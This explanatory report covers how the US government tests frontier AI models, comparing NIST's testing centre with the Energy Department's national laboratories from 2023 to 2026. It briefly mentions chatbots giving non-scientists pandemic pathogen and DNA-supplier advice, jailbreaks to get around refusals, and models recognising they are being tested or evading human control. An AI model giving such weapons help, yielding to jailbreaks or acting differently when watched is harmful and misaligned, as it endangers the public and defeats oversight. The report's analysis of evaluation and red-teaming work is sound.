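# The US Department of Energy's National Laboratories as a Home for Frontier AI Testing

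## Frontier model testing, NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories

The United States government tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to find out whether they could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Since 2023, a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, has done much of this work. Lawmakers and analysts have repeatedly proposed that the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, work with the centre or replace it. The choice of agency matters because only people with the right knowledge and clearances can examine some of the dangers, and because AI companies hand over their models voluntarily and could stop.

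### How a government test runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The most common kind uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments, divides benchmark evaluation into three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published by CAISI, as the NIST centre was then called, is a convenient example of these stages. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that its developer, Z.ai, has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who has them can run it.

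Testers start with a broad threat, such as AI helping hackers, and narrow it until a model can pass or fail. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks CAISI used, tests whether a model can build a working attack on a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected 41 recent flaws. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixed the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers record how far it gets, from crashing the engine to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the markers, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

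Writing tasks like these takes subject knowledge, which the testing agency can get from outside partners. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks that came out of a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Some unclassified tasks still have to stay private, because a model trained on the questions can answer from memory. CAISI (2026) tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it level with an American model about eight months old, whereas the developer's own figures put it level with American models about two months old. Some of CAISI's tests were non-public. Leaked questions may not fully explain the gap, since DeepSeek also chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI had committed to its list before seeing the results.

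Next, the testers need access to the model. They can send prompts through the developer's interface (the API) to a model running on the company's machines, as CAISI did with the OpenAI and Anthropic models, or they can obtain the weights and run the model themselves. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models, CAISI downloaded the weights from the public sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled.

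Testing through the interface takes little computing power but leaves the tester dependent on the company. Unless the two sides arrange otherwise, the company may also be able to see the prompts, which is a problem if they contain weapons secrets. Hosting the weights keeps the prompts private but requires more hardware and creates more ways for the test to go wrong. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one Z.ai serves to users, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check its set-up. The weights of a closed American model are among the company's most valuable property, so a government host has to be able to protect them from theft.

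Testers must also decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. When a model refuses a task, they learn little about whether it could have done it. CAISI therefore ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 without system-level safeguards, such as filters outside the model. It did not remove the refusal behavior that developers train into the model itself, so the scores may still understate what the models can do.

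Testing safeguards requires the version of a model that the public gets. CAISI gave each model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first unchanged and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which have no openly malicious wording. In red teaming, experts go beyond a fixed list of requests and try whatever they can think of to make a model produce harmful output. CAISI has automated part of that search. For an open-weight model, all these results give only a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

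Scoring is easy when a computer can check the result. For example, an attack on a browser engine either works or fails. Written answers need a grader, which can be a human expert or another model with a marking guide. CAISI's biology safeguards test used model graders and measured whether the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were accurate. That is reasonable for a test of refusals, but it can't show whether an answer would help anyone make a weapon, because a long, confident recipe that fails in the laboratory would count against the model as much as one that works.

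A closer measure of danger is uplift, the difference between what people can do with a model and what others can do without it. The centre published draft guidance on measuring it, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24, with comments open until February 22.

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

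pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap means about fourteen times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The score is useful for ranking models and measuring how far one country trails another. But it gives equal weight to fields as different as mathematics and hacking, and an official can't determine from the score alone whether a model has become dangerous in any one of them.

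The last step is to report the results. CAISI published both of these assessments with their methods and error margins, but they covered models whose weights were already public. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards for testing.

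### When a test has to be classified

The two published assessments needed no secret information, so CAISI could run them on commercial cloud hardware and use models to grade the written answers. A test of nuclear weapons knowledge involves secrets almost from the start, because a good list of questions reveals which steps in building a bomb are hard. The grader must already know the correct answers, and each mark reveals whether the model was right. The finished report may also show readers which model is worth stealing.

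Such a test therefore needs cleared people working on approved computers in approved rooms. To give them access to the model, either the developer must supply the weights or someone must build a protected connection to a copy of the model.

Hacking, like nuclear weapons, can call for secret tests. Under a presidential order on hacking from June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking and signals intelligence service, is to use a secret benchmark to decide which AI models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. CAISI has also tested hacking in the open. The same danger can need both secret and open tests, depending on how much the questions and answers would give away.

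On paper, the agencies have divided the work. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but not nuclear risk. The Department of Energy's *AI* overview gives the department's nuclear weapons agency the job of testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole government. The boundary is flexible, because the centre's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, as NIST announced, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

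### NIST and the testing centre

NIST (2026) describes itself as the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and much of its work still involves maintaining standards. It keeps official time, calibrates instruments and sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their own measurements. In computing, it is best known for its cybersecurity guidance.

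NIST usually publishes a draft, invites comments from anyone and then revises it. Companies can choose whether to follow the final version, unless another body writes it into a contract or a rule. The draft on benchmark evaluations had a 60-day comment period.

NIST has no regulatory power over AI, so it can't order a company to submit a model or delay a release if the test results are alarming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this restraint as policy in May 2025, saying of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

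The centre that does the testing has had three names:

- U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), from November 2023. It tested models and wrote voluntary guidance for developers. One draft listed in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) dealt with the risk that people would deliberately misuse a model to cause harm.
- Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025. Lutnick made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and it stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers.
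- Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), from the autumn of 2026. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported the order of September 29 that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The centre's new name was in use by October 12, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

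### The Energy Department and its laboratories

The Department of Energy (DOE) is an energy ministry, a large funder of physical science and the builder of the country's nuclear weapons. It does most of its research in 17 national laboratories, which its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists alongside the offices that run the department. Several of the laboratories date back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

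Two parts of the department matter most here. The Office of Science oversees ten of the laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, and funds research, most of which is published. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress created in 1999 as a partly self-governing agency within DOE, maintains the nuclear stockpile and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

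NNSA oversees the three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of the weapon. The remaining four laboratories belong to other parts of the department. Both groups do secret and open work. Oak Ridge has classified programmes, and Livermore publishes a great deal of ordinary science.

Few people in these laboratories are federal employees. DOE owns the sites and sets the missions, while outside organisations hire the staff and manage the work. For example, Stanford University runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, and a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell runs Sandia. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which DOE staffs itself.

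The other 16 are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal form for long-term work that an agency can't do as well with its own staff or through ordinary contracts. An FFRDC can have access to government and company data that a normal contractor could not. In return, it must act in the public interest and stay free of conflicts of interest. NIST also sponsors an FFRDC, which focuses on cybersecurity and is operated by the non-profit MITRE.

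Responsibility for Restricted Data sets DOE apart. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines this as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except where the government has declassified it. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. The government has held that this applies even to information that a private person works out from public sources.

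The courts have never settled how broadly that claim applies. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere. If the claim holds, an accurate enough answer from an AI model could be Restricted Data, and so could the tester's notes on it.

Access to Restricted Data normally requires a DOE clearance. A Q clearance covers Restricted Data up to Top Secret, while an L clearance covers only the lowest level, Confidential. A Commerce Department employee with an ordinary Top Secret clearance would generally still need one of these before grading a model's answers on warhead design. Every reader must also have a need to know the information, whatever their clearance.

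The laboratories also have testbeds, facilities with computers, data and tools set up for testing AI systems. Seven laboratories had dedicated testbeds, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. They range from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes, and some of DOE's systems can hold classified data. Many are mainly for trying out new kinds of chip, so the number of testbeds is a poor guide to how many frontier models DOE could examine. Laboratory teams also use the testbeds for red teaming.

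### Eight criteria for comparing the agencies

Eight criteria serve to compare NIST, DOE and the other candidates:

- Subject expertise: whether the agency has people who can write a hard question about a weapon, a pathogen or a computer network, and can tell when a fluent answer is wrong.
- Secure facilities: whether it has rooms, networks and computers fit for classified questions, and for a company's unreleased weights.
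- Computing: whether it can run the largest models itself, at the moment a test is due. A supercomputer that is fully booked for other work is of limited help.
- Staff: whether it can hire and keep people who understand frontier models. A nuclear physicist can judge an answer about plutonium without knowing how to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.
- Independence: whether its findings are safe from pressure by the companies and by politicians. Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings.
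- Developers' trust: whether companies will give it early access and versions without safeguards, while testing remains voluntary.
- Openness: whether outsiders can read the methods and results. Classified work limits this by design, but unclassified work is no guarantee of it. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported, and the draft on uplift that followed later that month was guidance on method.
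- Legal authority: whether it can require a test, protect what a company gives it, and do anything about a bad result.

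## 2023: Executive Order 14110 divides the work and NIST gets the institute

### The Energy Department's case before the order

On September 7, 2023, less than two months before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Senate Energy Committee held a hearing on DOE and AI. Its chairman, Joe Manchin, opened by describing an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students who weren't scientists had asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour, Manchin said, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders, according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*. He asked what DOE and its laboratories could do about it.

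DOE's answer began with its existing resources. In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, David Turk (2023) listed four of the world's ten fastest publicly ranked supercomputers, 34 research facilities that serve outside scientists, and a laboratory workforce of more than 70,000. He also argued that companies can't fully understand the dangers of their own models, because much of the relevant information belongs to the intelligence agencies and the weapons laboratories. This argument is stronger than the one about computers, since companies can rent more processors but can't buy access to weapons secrets.

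Turk told the senators that NNSA was already analysing the output of AI models with industry and developing safeguards against misuse. DOE was also using its knowledge of nuclear weapons to study how much AI could speed up a country's development of a nuclear bomb.

Rick Stevens, who led computing research at Argonne, was more interested in scale. He said at the hearing that more than 100 large language models were in circulation in China and more than 1,000 in the United States, and that people checking them by hand would never keep up. He wanted to use DOE's supercomputers and other AI systems to do the checking. In his written statement, *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), he called DOE a "trusted neutral party" for assessing models that others had built. DOE would develop the methods and could then pass them to whichever agencies regulated AI. He also wanted to keep the most powerful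 models in secure enclaves, closed computing environments where staff could study them.

Both halves of that argument have weaknesses. The count of a thousand models overstates the job of frontier testing, since only a few companies build frontier models. As for neutrality, Stevens also proposed that DOE build the world's most powerful AI systems for science, in partnership with industry and on the scale of the Manhattan Project. An agency with its own models to promote and industry partners to keep may still test fairly, but outsiders would have reason to check.

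Another witness, Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer then at Georgetown University, was cautious about the MIT experiment. She told Manchin that many steps lie between having a genetic sequence and causing large-scale harm. Her remark arguably helped DOE's case, because a tester has to know those steps to judge whether a chatbot's answer matters.

The senators' main worry about DOE was espionage. John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, said that more than 4,000 Chinese nationals worked at the laboratories as of 2021 and that Beijing could pressure their families. Turk replied that DOE barred anyone who had joined a foreign talent recruitment programme, placed extra restrictions on six sensitive technologies, including AI, and had counterintelligence staff covering every laboratory. He and Stevens also warned that the laboratories depended on foreign-born researchers.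 The exchange bears on whether a company would trust a laboratory with its model weights, though open science and classified work carry very different risks.

No one at the hearing proposed moving AI testing from NIST to DOE. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked how the two could work together on risk assessment, Stevens described "good conversations" about combining DOE's resources with NIST's framework for managing AI risks. NIST staff were already attending working groups the laboratories had set up on assessing large models. Turk wanted DOE to do even more with NIST.

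Most of the hearing was about building AI and using it for science. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* (2023) covered it as a bid for leadership in research and development. Taylor (2023) reported in *Manchin Seeks to Expand DOE Role in AI Research* that Manchin spoke of DOE's "natural leadership" in AI and opposed "creating duplicate new programs at other agencies". Turk presented FASST, DOE's proposal for a large AI programme, at the hearing. By the autumn of 2023, DOE had a strong claim to expertise in some of AI's dangers, but it hadn't asked to run the government's testing.

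### What the order assigned to each agency

Biden signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1 gave the Commerce and Energy departments separate tasks, both due within 270 days.

Section 4.1(b) required the energy secretary to develop a plan for DOE's own model evaluation tools and testbeds, and then to carry it out "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". Because a president can't appropriate funds by executive order, carrying out the plan depended on money that DOE already had or that Congress might give it.

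At a minimum, the tools had to test whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy security threat or hazard. They also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do, which in practice meant preparing for the next models as well as the current ones. This requirement was sensible because a new model can make last year's test questions too easy.

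DOE also had to develop guardrails that would reduce these risks, but the order gave it no power to make companies build them into their models. DOE could do all this work only to guard against the threats, so it could not use the programme to explore how AI might help design weapons.

Where the secretary thought it appropriate, DOE was to coordinate with other agencies that oversee the security of a critical infrastructure sector, as DOE does for energy, and to consult AI companies, academics, civil society and outside evaluators. The order also instructed DOE, twice in one paragraph, to use existing solutions. That fits an agency that already owned testbeds, and it suggests that the White House wanted results within months and wasn't planning a new institution at DOE.

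NIST's task, in section 4.1(a), was to write guidance. It had to produce:

- a companion for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks;
- a similar companion to its guide on secure software development;
- guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, especially where it could cause harm, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the named examples;
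- guidelines that would help developers red-team their own models, with an exception for AI used as part of a national security system.

For that last item, the most important developers were those building "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large, general-purpose models that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

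NIST would provide guidance on how to test AI, while DOE would own some of the facilities and tools for testing. NIST had to coordinate its guidance as a whole with DOE and one other department. It also had to coordinate with DOE and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to develop testbeds and help make them available.

The order named biological threats for both DOE and NIST, nuclear and chemical threats only for DOE, and cybersecurity only for NIST. Attacks on power grids and other infrastructure would involve DOE in cybersecurity too, however. The order also defined a testbed as a place for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing", a description that classified nuclear work can only partly meet.

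The order gave its main study of AI and weapons of mass destruction to a third department, Homeland Security. Under section 4.4, the department had 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had to consult DOE, the country's nuclear weapons agency, and others, and send the President recommendations on regulating AI models that posed this risk.

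NIST and DOE got no enforcement power or new money, and section 4.1 did not require companies to give either of them a model to test. A separate part of the order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report certain training plans and safety test results to Commerce, but these reports did not give the government access to the models. However good DOE's tools were, it would still need permission to use them on an unreleased model.

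### How the institute came to NIST

The order didn't mention an AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce announced the institute on November 1, 2023, while Secretary Gina Raimondo was in England for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models" (Department of Commerce, 2023).

This phrase gave NIST a larger role than the order had. Section 4.1(a) was mostly about helping others test. The announcement put the NIST institute in charge of evaluation across the government, including in fields where DOE was supposed to build the tools. Much of the later argument about where testing belongs goes back to this step, which the administration took by press release, without a vote in Congress.

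Officials gave several brief reasons at the time for placing the institute at NIST. Raimondo said the institute would build on NIST's long history of developing standards. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, delivered at Bletchley Park, she praised NIST's "scientifically grounded definitions, metrics, and frameworks" and promised a formal partnership with Britain's new institute. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, spoke of drawing on talent from NIST and the wider AI community, and of bringing industry, civil society and government agencies together. When Commerce named the institute's leaders in February 2024, it said more plainly that the institute existed to support the duties the order had assigned to Commerce, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

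Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, gave a fuller account in a July 2024 interview, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). She had worked on the order at the White House, so she knew both sides of the decision, but by then she also had reason to defend the institute. She said that government bodies seldom combine research, testing and guidance, and that the institute needed all three because so much about AI models was still unknown and each kind of work would improve the others. She said the institute was at NIST partly because NIST had a long record of basic research that fed into guidance.

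None of these officials explained why NIST was a better choice than DOE. Raimondo didn't mention DOE in her speech, nor did Commerce in its announcement, and Kelly named it as one of several agencies that could help with biological risks. No formal comparison of the two agencies has come to light, though the White House may have made one privately. From the public record, one can only judge which of the possible reasons would have favoured NIST.

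#### Existing work on AI risk

NIST's best claim to the institute was the AI Risk Management Framework, which it had published in January 2023. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had required NIST to write such a framework. The order then directed NIST to extend it, so an institute at NIST could continue work already under way.

The same 2020 law also gave DOE an AI research programme, which weakens the legal argument for NIST. But Congress had asked NIST for guidance that any organisation could use, so NIST was the obvious choice if guidance was going to be the main product.

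NIST also had some experience as a tester. Since 2017 it had evaluated face recognition software that developers submitted voluntarily and ranked the results. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) cited this work in arguing for a permanent testing institute at NIST. Face recognition testing gave NIST little preparation, though, for judging whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. That is much harder to establish than whether two photographs show the same person, which NIST can know in advance.

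#### Trust in an agency that doesn't regulate

Kelly stressed that the institute wasn't a regulator, and she hoped companies would be eager to work with it. Raimondo had helped secure the safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023, so Commerce already had a relationship with those companies.

However, DOE didn't regulate AI companies either. The argument is a reason not to give the job to an enforcement agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, but it is hardly a reason to choose NIST over a national laboratory. Turk's testimony shows that industry was already working with NNSA on nuclear risks.

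There is better evidence that at least one developer supported NIST. Anthropic had called more funding for NIST a "shovel-ready" idea, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. These agreements show that NIST could win companies' cooperation, but not that DOE would have failed to, since the companies weren't choosing between the two.

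VentureBeat also quoted the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, who read the choice of NIST as a sign that the administration wanted the institute to be "science-forward versus politics forward". This is an outsider's inference, and it would favour NIST over a White House office but not over the national laboratories, which are also scientific institutions.

#### Openness

At the institute's first workshop, on November 17, 2023, an official promised that its new consortium's work would be "open and transparent" (NIST, 2023). The consortium grew to more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. Guidance has to be open because companies are unlikely to adopt a method they can't read.

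DOE says it has made more than three million research items public and that some of its testbeds are open to outside researchers. But its special advantage in AI testing was its classified work, so an institute there would have needed both a public and a secret part from the start. NIST could begin with the public part and look for help with the rest.

#### Foreign partners

The timing suggests that diplomacy mattered. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley Park summit, and Raimondo announced the American one there. Commerce's first statement promised cooperation with similar bodies in allied countries. In May 2024, as a summit opened in Seoul, the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out plans for a global network of institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November.

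Kelly wanted the network to bring technical staff together, share research and agree on common ways of measuring risk. She noted that NIST had long done this kind of work, which is one of the better reasons for choosing it over DOE. DOE's laboratories cooperate with foreign scientists in many fields, but a nuclear weapons laboratory would have been an awkward host for an open network of researchers from a dozen governments, particularly after the questions Barrasso had raised.

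#### Speed

Commerce could set up the institute at once because it didn't need a new law. Speed would explain why the administration didn't ask Congress for a new agency, but not why it chose Commerce over DOE, which could also act under its existing authority. By December 2023 DOE was setting up an office to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies across its programmes and laboratories. In either department, an institute without a law or a secure budget would be easy for the next administration to change.

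On this evidence, the institute probably went to NIST because the order gave Commerce a long list of documents to write, and NIST already wrote documents of that kind. The breadth of the agenda also helped NIST, because Commerce wanted standards for identifying AI-generated content as well as tests for dangerous capabilities, and weapons expertise is no use for writing those standards.

These are good reasons for NIST to write the standards, but less convincing ones for it to lead the testing of weapons risks. No official claimed that NIST knew more than DOE about nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and Kelly planned to gather that knowledge from other agencies. The choice made sense if those agencies would lend their experts and secure rooms when the institute needed them. The order had created duties to coordinate, but an agency could meet them by holding a few meetings, without lending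 experts or rooms.

### What the Energy Department delivered

Six weeks after the order, Helena Fu, the head of DOE's new Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, described DOE's tasks under it to a House committee. She reported in *Testimony of Helena Fu* (2023) that DOE was already red-teaming AI models and helping Commerce with guidance and benchmarks. Testing dangerous models under section 4.1(b) was one of many tasks the order gave DOE. Others included building foundation models for science, training 500 scientists, studying how AI could help run the electric grid, and advising on which models and computing clusters should fall under the reporting rules.

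The 270 days ended on July 26, 2024. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that DOE had developed and expanded its testbeds and evaluation tools and was using the testbeds to assess the safety and security of models. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) described DOE's contribution as testbeds for AI hardware and software, including privacy-protecting technologies. Kelly said a few days later that no agency had missed a deadline under the order.

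NIST met its deadline by publishing final guidance on generative AI and secure software, along with a draft from the AI Safety Institute on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The draft was open for comment for 45 days. DOE's results were harder to judge from outside, because an expanded testbed could be a major new facility or a few more processors, and DOE had been building testbeds for decades before the order. The order had also set an easy standard, since it required a plan and made the rest depend on available funds.

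By late October 2024, DOE had used its tools to test the risk that models posed to nuclear security, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Nuclear security was one of the six areas on the order's list and the one where DOE had the least competition. The institute at NIST had started testing major new models before their release, according to the same announcement. Within a year of the order, both agencies were testing models, and the order's split between guidance and tools had given way to a split by subject.

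DOE and NIST also signed a memorandum of understanding in 2024, which they made public after an October presidential memorandum on national security confirmed the institute's central role. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department and DOE Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, they intended to use the agreement to develop classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks and to work on privacy technologies.

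The agreement gave NIST the partners it needed for classified work. NIST and the institute were also to lend their technical expertise to DOE and its laboratories. DOE had the weapons experts and secure computers, while the institute was hiring people who knew how frontier models behave, including Paul Christiano, its head of safety, who had helped invent a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback.

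### What remained after the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, another order required a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked one. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI. Where they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

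The revocation ended DOE's duties to build evaluation tools for the six areas, develop guardrails and consult outsiders. It left the laboratories' computers, staff and clearances in place. DOE's nuclear responsibilities come from acts of Congress, and it was already studying AI's nuclear risks before Biden signed the order.

Some of what DOE had set up lasted for a while, at least on paper. The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which Fu had led, was still on the department's list of offices in September 2025. DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?*, a later overview written after the government switched to that term, still describes work on testbeds and model assessment. However, these assessments concern the "scientific capabilities" of models and their thresholds and performance. That is broader and vaguer than the revoked order's list of weapons and infrastructure threats, and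 it fits a department that wants to use AI for science as much as to test it for danger.

The institute at NIST was more vulnerable than DOE's laboratories, which had existed for decades. It was barely a year old and owed its origin to the revoked order. In March 2025 Brookings still described it as temporary and urged Congress to give it a permanent legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had chaired the House task force on AI, had promised in February to reintroduce a bill that would do so. Until such a bill passed, the commerce secretary could rename the institute, redirect it or close it.

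## 2024: the FASST proposal

While DOE was carrying out its duties under the order, it was also seeking support for a much larger programme, FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology). Turk had presented the idea to senators in 2023. DOE formally announced it in May 2024 and published a roadmap on July 16, ten days before the order's 270-day deadline.

The idea came from the laboratories, whose staff published a 200-page report on AI for science, energy and security in the summer of 2023 and used it to brief Congress (Taylor, 2023, *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*). The six uses of AI it proposed included models for scientific discovery, control of complex machines, and software engineering, but not testing companies' models. Stevens, one of the report's lead organisers, told a DOE advisory committee that the department was "probably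 not the right organization to be the lead on monitoring and regulation".

DOE could test models without regulating them, and a month later Stevens proposed to the Senate that it serve as a neutral assessor. But he was asking for money to build AI, in an effort he said could be several times the size of the Exascale Computing Project, the $1.8 billion programme behind DOE's newest supercomputers.

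### The four parts of FASST

Turk launched FASST at an AI exhibition in Washington, where he asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Fu told Axios that the programme would take on problems companies wouldn't or couldn't invest in, and would focus less on the general models behind chatbots.

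The roadmap, in the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security* (2024), promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". DOE's handout divided the work into four parts, and Fu's office used much the same wording in slides for a science advisory committee that September, the Department of Energy's *DOE’s Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024):

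- AI-ready data. DOE would prepare its scientific data, both secret and open, for use in AI, creating what it called "the world's largest, high-quality repository of AI-ready datasets". Partners outside the department could use the data to train, test and validate scientific models.
- Frontier-scale computing and platforms. DOE would build "the next generation of energy efficient AI-enabled supercomputing platforms", along with faster networks and storage, in partnership with private suppliers.
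- Safe, secure and trustworthy science-based models. DOE would "develop, train, test, the world's most powerful integrated AI models for science".
- AI applications. The models would help find new battery materials and cancer drugs, and support DOE's national security work. DOE would also connect them to robotic laboratories that run experiments on their own, producing data to train better models.

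A few weeks after the launch, Stevens listed 11 possible models, in fields from particle physics to the electric grid, and estimated that each would need about 100 people to develop and evaluate it, according to AIP's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). DOE would need about 2,000 more staff overall, and enough computing capacity for some 200,000 researchers to use the models each day. Building the models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, its most powerful machines. FASST would therefore have competed with any testing programme for computers and AI staff unless DOE got more of both.

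### How much of it was safety testing

The third part covered safety, but the models DOE promised to make safe were mostly its own. DOE said in its slides that developing large scientific models would help it "predict and manage emergent behaviors", meaning abilities or habits that appear in a large model without being designed. A laboratory that trains a model can watch such behaviour develop, which an outside tester usually can't. But DOE would not learn from its own models whether a company's chatbot could help someone build a bomb.

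DOE did have a programme for that. The same slides listed "testing and model evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and cyber threats" as part of DOE's work under Executive Order 14110. A separate slide described FASST as "a proposed initiative". The testing had already begun and didn't depend on Congress funding FASST.

FASST and NNSA's red teaming weren't always so separate. Axios mentioned the red teaming under FASST's goal of trustworthy AI, though it noted that NNSA was doing the work under the order. In September 2024, DOE also asked for advice on red teaming when it invited public comments on FASST in its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024). Only one of the notice's 16 questions was about testing models for danger: what DOE should consider in its current red teaming and safety tests, especially those concerned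 with weapons of mass destruction. The other 15 dealt with data, hardware, open-sourcing, applications, training and partnerships.

The roadmap announcement and the notice both suggest that testing was a small part of FASST. Neither gave a budget or staff number for testing, so counting questions is the best measure available, though a crude one.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

FASST needed money from Congress. On July 10, 2024, Manchin, by then an independent, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) to authorise FASST. Under the bill, the energy secretary would have 180 days to set up a "centralized AI program" with four components that closely matched FASST's.

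The bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion, according to Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs*. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money in a separate law. Research centres at eight or more laboratories would each receive at least $30 million a year, together making up at least a tenth of the annual total. Another tenth would go to education and training, and DOE would have to hire and train at least 500 researchers.

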